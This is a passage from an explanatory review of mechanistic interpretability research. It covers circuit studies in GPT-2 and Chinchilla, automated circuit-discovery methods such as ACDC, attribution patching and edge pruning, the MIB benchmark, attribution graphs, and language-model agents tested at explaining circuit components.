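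They wanted an algorithmic task because its separate steps are more likely to correspond to separate components, and because they thought such a task was more likely to be performed by a single circuit than by a mixture of many. They suspected that most behaviours of language models come from huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb, spread over many components. Greater-than and picking the answer letter are also algorithmic tasks.

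Success on such tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well the methods would work on others. The later studies do little to answer this objection, because most of them reuse the name task. Venkatesh chose it because researchers already knew its circuit, and Tigges and colleagues tracked its algorithm for much the same reason. Such studies can show whether a known mechanism recurs, but not how many behaviours have a mechanism of this kind.

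A related worry is that every circuit might be specific to its task. Merullo and colleagues described the worst case, in which a model handles every task in its own way and having a circuit for each is no better than having the whole model. They tested for this with a second task in GPT-2 medium. The prompt contains one solved example, followed by a description of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model has to name the colour of the pencil.

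Of the 32 heads that were among the most important for either task, 25 (78 per cent) were important for both. In both circuits, early heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the heads between these, which pass the movers information about which name to avoid in the name task and which object the question is about in the colour task. The name task uses inhibition heads for this, and the colour task uses three "content gatherer" heads, a term Merullo and colleagues took from the Chinchilla study because the heads have a similar role.

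GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but its answer was correct only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active but attended to all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and negative head 19.1 to divide their attention between the two wrong colours.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
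|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head 19.1 only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The researchers had to know the right answer to do this, so the experiment isn't a way to repair the model. The result for head 19.1 is also unsurprising, because this head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. When the researchers redirected them, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed more to the right answer, as expected from the name circuit. These two kinds of head therefore seem to interact in the same way on very different text.

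But Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because they expected it to need similar steps to the name task. Both require the model to select one item from a short list and copy it. They report essentially no overlap between the name circuit and the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. This is slightly overstated, since heads 5.5 and 6.9 belong to both, but the two circuits work in very different ways. The evidence for reuse is therefore limited to similar tasks, and it doesn't show how many groups of such tasks would cover most of what a model does.

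## How much human work each study took and what has been automated

No one seems to have published how many hours of work any of the three studies took. A few remarks by people involved allow only rough comparisons.

The name study had five authors. Nanda's page for his discussion with three of them gives no duration for the project. The authors ran out of time for at least one check, on the weights of the duplicate token heads. A Redwood researcher described this kind of work as a cycle in which something in the model looks odd, the researcher forms a vague idea, and a test shows the idea was only partly right.

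The greater-than study had three authors and began in REMIX, a month-long programme that Redwood Research first ran in the winter of 2022–23. Redwood wanted a larger group of people to explain model behaviours in parallel, using causal scrubbing as a common test. The authors finished the study after the programme and published it in April 2023, so it probably took about half a year at most, though how much of that time they spent working on it is unknown. They also had a head start, because Redwood had already built software for such experiments and one of them, Variengien, had worked on the name circuit.

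The Chinchilla study had seven authors. One of them, Nanda, called the search for the circuit "a many month manual slog", but this is an informal impression, since he was neither a main contributor nor the main adviser. Part of the effort went into extensively redesigning the team's codebase to handle large models, and later studies of Chinchilla could reuse that work.

These remarks don't show that circuit analysis takes longer in larger models. The three studies also differ in their tasks, their tools and their authors' experience, and the number of authors is weak evidence of how much time each one spent.

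A circuit study has four main steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a measure of success. They then find the components and connections that matter for that behaviour, work out what each component does, and test the explanation. They often repeat the sequence with different prompts. Automation has advanced furthest in finding the components and connections.

### Automating the search for connections

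Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). Conmy was also an author of the name study, and REMIX supported the project. A researcher still has to supply the prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, the level of detail at which to divide the model, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then does the patching:

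1. Store the model's activations on the corrupted prompts, and start with a "circuit" that contains every connection in the model.
2. Start at the output. Take one connection that feeds into it and replace the value it carries with the corrupted value.
3. If this makes the circuit's predictions much worse, restore the connection. Otherwise remove it for good.
4. After trying every connection into a component, go to the next component back, and continue until reaching the input.

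"Worse" here means further from the full model's predictions. ACDC measures this with the KL divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It removes a connection if

D(model, circuit without the connection) − D(model, circuit) < τ.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current circuit has a divergence of 0.10. If removing a connection raises the divergence to 0.12, the algorithm leaves it out because the increase is smaller than τ. If removing the next connection raises the divergence from 0.12 to 0.30, the algorithm keeps it. Each comparison starts from the current circuit, so many small increases can add up to a large one.

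The order of the tests can matter too. If two connections do the same job, removing the first has no effect, so ACDC deletes it. The second is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit may be faithful but omit half of a redundant mechanism, the problem Wang and colleagues' completeness test was meant to detect.

On the name task, ACDC took 8 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) to find a circuit of nine attention heads. All nine are in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, and Conmy and colleagues report that these nine are sufficient for the task. They include name movers and S-inhibition heads but no negative name movers. The appendix to the ACDC paper is inconsistent about whether they include previous token heads.

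A lower threshold recovered more of the circuit, including negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, but also kept several heads that aren't in the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold. This is expected, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's score improves the logit difference.

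On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it. Conmy and colleagues counted 262 connections in their version of that circuit, so ACDC recovered about 26 per cent of them. Some of the missing connections may not matter, because Conmy and colleagues connected every member of one group of components to every member of the next. Shi and colleagues later found that about half of the connections in a simplified version were unnecessary.

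These runs used settings that worked well. To see how much the settings matter, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and measured how well ACDC separated connections in the published circuits from all other connections. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted activations | Task's own metric, corrupted activations | KL divergence, activations set to zero |
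|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |

The successful greater-than run used the task's own metric, which scored 0.461 across the whole range of thresholds. The method can therefore do well at one threshold and still do poorly across the range. Someone studying a new behaviour has no published circuit to compare with, so they can't easily tell which setting works well.

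The published circuits are also an imperfect standard. Conmy and colleagues note that the people who found them by hand probably included unnecessary connections and missed important ones. ACDC improved on the manual work in one case, a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. It found a head that the original researchers had added only later, to improve their circuit's performance. It also showed how this head connects to the others, which they had no software to test.

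Conmy and colleagues conclude that ACDC doesn't fully automate the patching step, because it misses some components and is sensitive to its settings. This fits their results better than their earlier claim that it does. ACDC also doesn't determine what any of the heads do. The names "name mover" and "S-inhibition head" in its output come from the manual study.

### Faster searches

ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every connection, and the number of connections grows much faster than the number of components. Attribution patching avoids this with an approximation. It uses the gradient, which measures how much the result would change in response to a very small change in an activation, and assumes that the same rate holds for a large one:

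estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient.

If corrupting the prompt lowers an activation from 2.0 to 0.5, and the logit difference changes by 0.4 for each unit of that activation, the estimated effect on the logit difference is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this estimate to connections. Scoring every connection in the model takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. On average across the paper's tasks, the scores matched published circuits better than ACDC did.

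The approximation fails where the response is nonlinear. For example, when an attention head gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change in its query has little effect, so the gradient is close to zero, but a large change could make the head attend to a different token. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov addresses this with integrated gradients, which combine gradients from several points between the corrupted and the clean input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, says the aim is to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

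Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as a training problem instead. They leave the model's weights unchanged and give each connection a number z between 0 and 1, which sets the mix of information it carries:

value carried = z × clean value + (1 − z) × corrupted value.

Training adjusts the z values to keep the circuit's predictions close to the model's, while a penalty reduces the number of active connections. At the end, each z becomes either 0 or 1. Unlike attribution patching, this method accounts for how the connections affect one another, because it adjusts all the z values together.

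Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on the name task in GPT-2 small, using one GPU and removing 96.6 per cent of the connections each time. A lower divergence means a closer match to the model.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5 h 13 min | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 3 h 24 min |
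| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 min | 0.20 | 51 min |

ACDC took five hours in Bhaskar and colleagues' run but eight minutes in the earlier one. The earlier run used only 50 sentences from one template and treated each head as a single unit. Bhaskar and colleagues used 200 sentences from 30 templates and separated each head's queries, keys and values, which creates many more connections to test.

The fastest method on small datasets also gave the worst match. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so neither ACDC nor attribution patching did well at this circuit size. Syed and colleagues found that attribution patching beats ACDC, but they used a different measure, agreement with published circuits. A method can rank the published connections highly and still leave out something that the model needs to produce the right output.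 Edge pruning has an advantage in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison because it directly minimises the divergence, though they tested each circuit on sentences that they had not used to find it.

They also recovered two circuits exactly in small transformers whose programs they knew, and then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and about 3.9 million connections. The model's task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using prompts with written instructions and another using prompts with three solved examples.

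| Prompt | Connections in circuit | Model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,041 | 82% | 79.25% | 90% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

Each circuit contains less than 0.04 per cent of the connections, and the two share 653 of them. The circuits are less faithful than their accuracies suggest. Each is about as accurate as the model but gives a different answer to about one question in ten (last column), so in some cases one must be right where the other is wrong.

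CodeLlama is the largest model in which these studies searched for a circuit connection by connection, and the search needed 32 GPUs. It is much smaller than Chinchilla, where researchers worked by hand and looked for components instead of individual connections. The CodeLlama search found over a thousand connections, and people still have to work out what they do. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of the circuit and say that interpreting the rest remains a challenge.

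### A common benchmark

ACDC, attribution patching and edge pruning each looked best in the study that introduced it. The benchmark MIB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on the same tasks. These are the name task, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the name task, so that the methods' results can be checked against it.

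Each method must produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. A circuit's faithfulness f is scaled so that 0 is the score with every component ablated and 1 is the full model's score. The corrected 93 per cent for greater-than is on the same kind of scale.

Mueller and colleagues then calculate two areas from the curve of f against circuit size. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find the components that help most with the task. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the model. If a circuit omits the negative name movers and reaches f = 1.2, the extra 0.2 improves its result on the first measure but counts as an error on the second. Earlier studies often mixed the two aims, for example by searching for every component with an effect but counting only a high score as success.

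Attribution methods and methods that train a mask, such as edge pruning, were best at finding circuits. The benchmark separately tests methods for finding where a model represents a given variable, such as the position of the right answer. Distributed alignment search did best on these tests, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. A person still has to propose the variable before distributed alignment search can look for it.

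MIB also has a private test set. For the name task, this set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which makes it harder for a method to succeed by fitting particular sentences. The benchmark does not measure how much work the methods save, or whether anyone can understand the circuits they find.

### Graphs for single prompts

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in a 2025 Transformer Circuits Thread paper on circuit tracing, automate a different part of the work. The circuits above consist mostly of whole attention heads and MLPs, and people then have to work out what each one does. Attribution graphs instead use the features of cross-layer transcoders, which are meant to be easier to interpret.

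Once researchers have trained the transcoders, software can build a graph for any prompt. The software records which features are active, calculates how strongly each one affects later features and the output, and removes those with little influence. The researcher doesn't need to design a matching corrupted prompt, so the method suits ordinary text better than path patching does.

People still have to read the graph. They look at texts that activate a feature to decide what it represents, combine features that seem to have the same role, and trace the main routes to the answer. They also have to check the result in the original model, because the transcoders only approximate its MLPs. This can take hours for one prompt, and the explanation applies only to that prompt. The graph can also be hard to interpret. In Goodfire's graph for one sentence about a war, some influential features had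 no obvious connection with comparing years.

Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this was difficult to quantify. The figure depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying, but it gives a rough idea of how often the human effort succeeds. The three circuit studies don't provide this, because each reports a single behaviour. The figure can't be compared with the 87 per cent for the name circuit, which measures how much of the model's preference the circuit keeps.

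### Training a policy to choose heads

By 2026, researchers were trying to automate the decisions that people make during an analysis. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a small neural network to decide which of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to ablate next. It learned by reinforcement learning, meaning that it tried heads and received a reward after each attempt:

reward = (fall in the logit difference on the task) − (rise in prediction error on ordinary English text).

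The second term discourages the network from choosing heads that damage the model in general. Training on the name task and an induction task took 2.5 to 6 hours on one GPU.

On the name task, the network selected head 8.10 most often, and its ten most frequent selections included three of the four S-inhibition heads. It selected none of the name movers. Removing a single name mover does little damage because other heads compensate, and name mover 9.6 ranked only 138th out of 144 when Khadka ablated every head separately. The method therefore finds bottlenecks, the heads that the model can't easily do without. Khadka acknowledges that these are not the same as the circuit, and that finding redundant heads would require ablating several at once.

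Ablating each of the 144 heads in turn is simpler and would have found the same heads. Khadka did this to calculate the best possible choice, as a benchmark for the network. The network tried up to 50 heads in each round, after 200,000 steps of training. Training it would be worthwhile if it could then skip most of the search on a new task, but the evidence for this is weak. On a third task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the network scored 1.467 without being told which of its two training tasks to treat the new one as. Random choices scored 1.395 and the best possible score was 2.175.

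The network's score rose to 2.103 when it could test five heads at each step and keep the best. But that takes up to 250 tests over 50 steps, more than trying every head once. The network matched the best score with only one head per step when Khadka labelled the new task as induction, but it did worse than random when he labelled it as the name task. Someone would therefore need to know in advance which known task the new one resembles. The approach might be more useful for combinations of heads, where there are too many to try them all, but Khadka has not tested this.

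### Agents that explain components

Explaining what a component does is harder to automate, because it requires ideas as well as measurements. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent for this step from Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives a list of the components in a known circuit and examines them one at a time. In each round, it reads the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses, and chooses the next experiments. It can patch activations, look at where a head attends, convert intermediate states into word predictions, and write its own prompts. It gives a final description of each component after about 4.5 rounds and 14 tool uses. A final step groups components with similar descriptions.

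The researchers tested the agent on six published circuits, including the name and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. A second language model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions with one from the original study. The agent often agreed with the experts, but a simpler system did about as well. That system gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and prompted it once for an explanation, with no chance to run further tests.

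One reason for caution is that an agent can match the published descriptions by chance. The greater-than circuit has only two groups of components in this test, so matching descriptions at random would be right about half the time. The published descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete, so an agent could lose marks for a correct answer. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in a Pythia model as a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

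A more serious problem is that the agent may have memorized the answer. When the researchers asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the classes of heads, their functions and their positions in the model. It named all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads correctly. The list also contained mistakes. For example, it put head 2.2 among the duplicate token heads as well as the previous token heads. GPT-5, which acted as the judge, showed signs of having memorized the circuit too.

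Nobody could have learned this from the agent's ordinary output, because Claude did not mention recognising the task, seldom used the original paper's terms and gave imperfect explanations. For some other circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone, without having memorised the published one.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with scrambled versions of themselves:

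result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result.

Performance fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. An agent that only recited the paper would have done equally well at every value of α, so this agent must have used the evidence. Below 0.7, performance hardly changed, which may be because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because enough of the real pattern remained visible. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it covers only the name task.

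Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They used this to score each grouping from −1 to 1 on how well it puts similar heads together. For the name circuit in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28, so the agent found some real structure, but less than the experts did. The test applies only to the grouping, so a system could group the heads correctly and still describe them wrongly.

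Better tools may not be enough to improve such agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports no clear gains from giving them current mechanistic tools, such as activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Some agents investigate a model by its behaviour alone, so the extra information from the model's internals has to be worth the effort of interpreting it.

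### Testing agents on circuits they cannot have memorised

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. This avoided testing an agent on circuits it might remember. They left out two models of the name task for the same reason, since that circuit had been published.

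Their agent, HyVE, also receives the circuit in advance. It observes a component, forms a hypothesis about what the component does, and designs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again. At the end, it assigns each component one of five general roles, describes it in words, and works out what the whole circuit does. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two of these models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the descriptions, and the lower of the two grades counted.

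| Language model | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The results in the first column are weaker than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, so always choosing that role would be right 44 per cent of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best model averaged only 0.59 on them. The circuits are also small, averaging about two components each, compared with 26 heads in the name circuit.

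Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. With Claude, HyVE explained 8 of the 10 components correctly. With GPT-5.4, it got 6 right and 3 partly right. Other researchers had published this circuit in 2025, so Claude and GPT-5.4 could have been helped by memory of that work. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for naturally trained models in general.

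The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often at testing them, because they planned incomplete tests, wrote code that did not run, or stopped before settling the question. For now, this limits how much labour the agents can save, because anyone relying on an agent's explanation has to check whether its experiments support it, and for a new circuit there is no published answer to compare it with.
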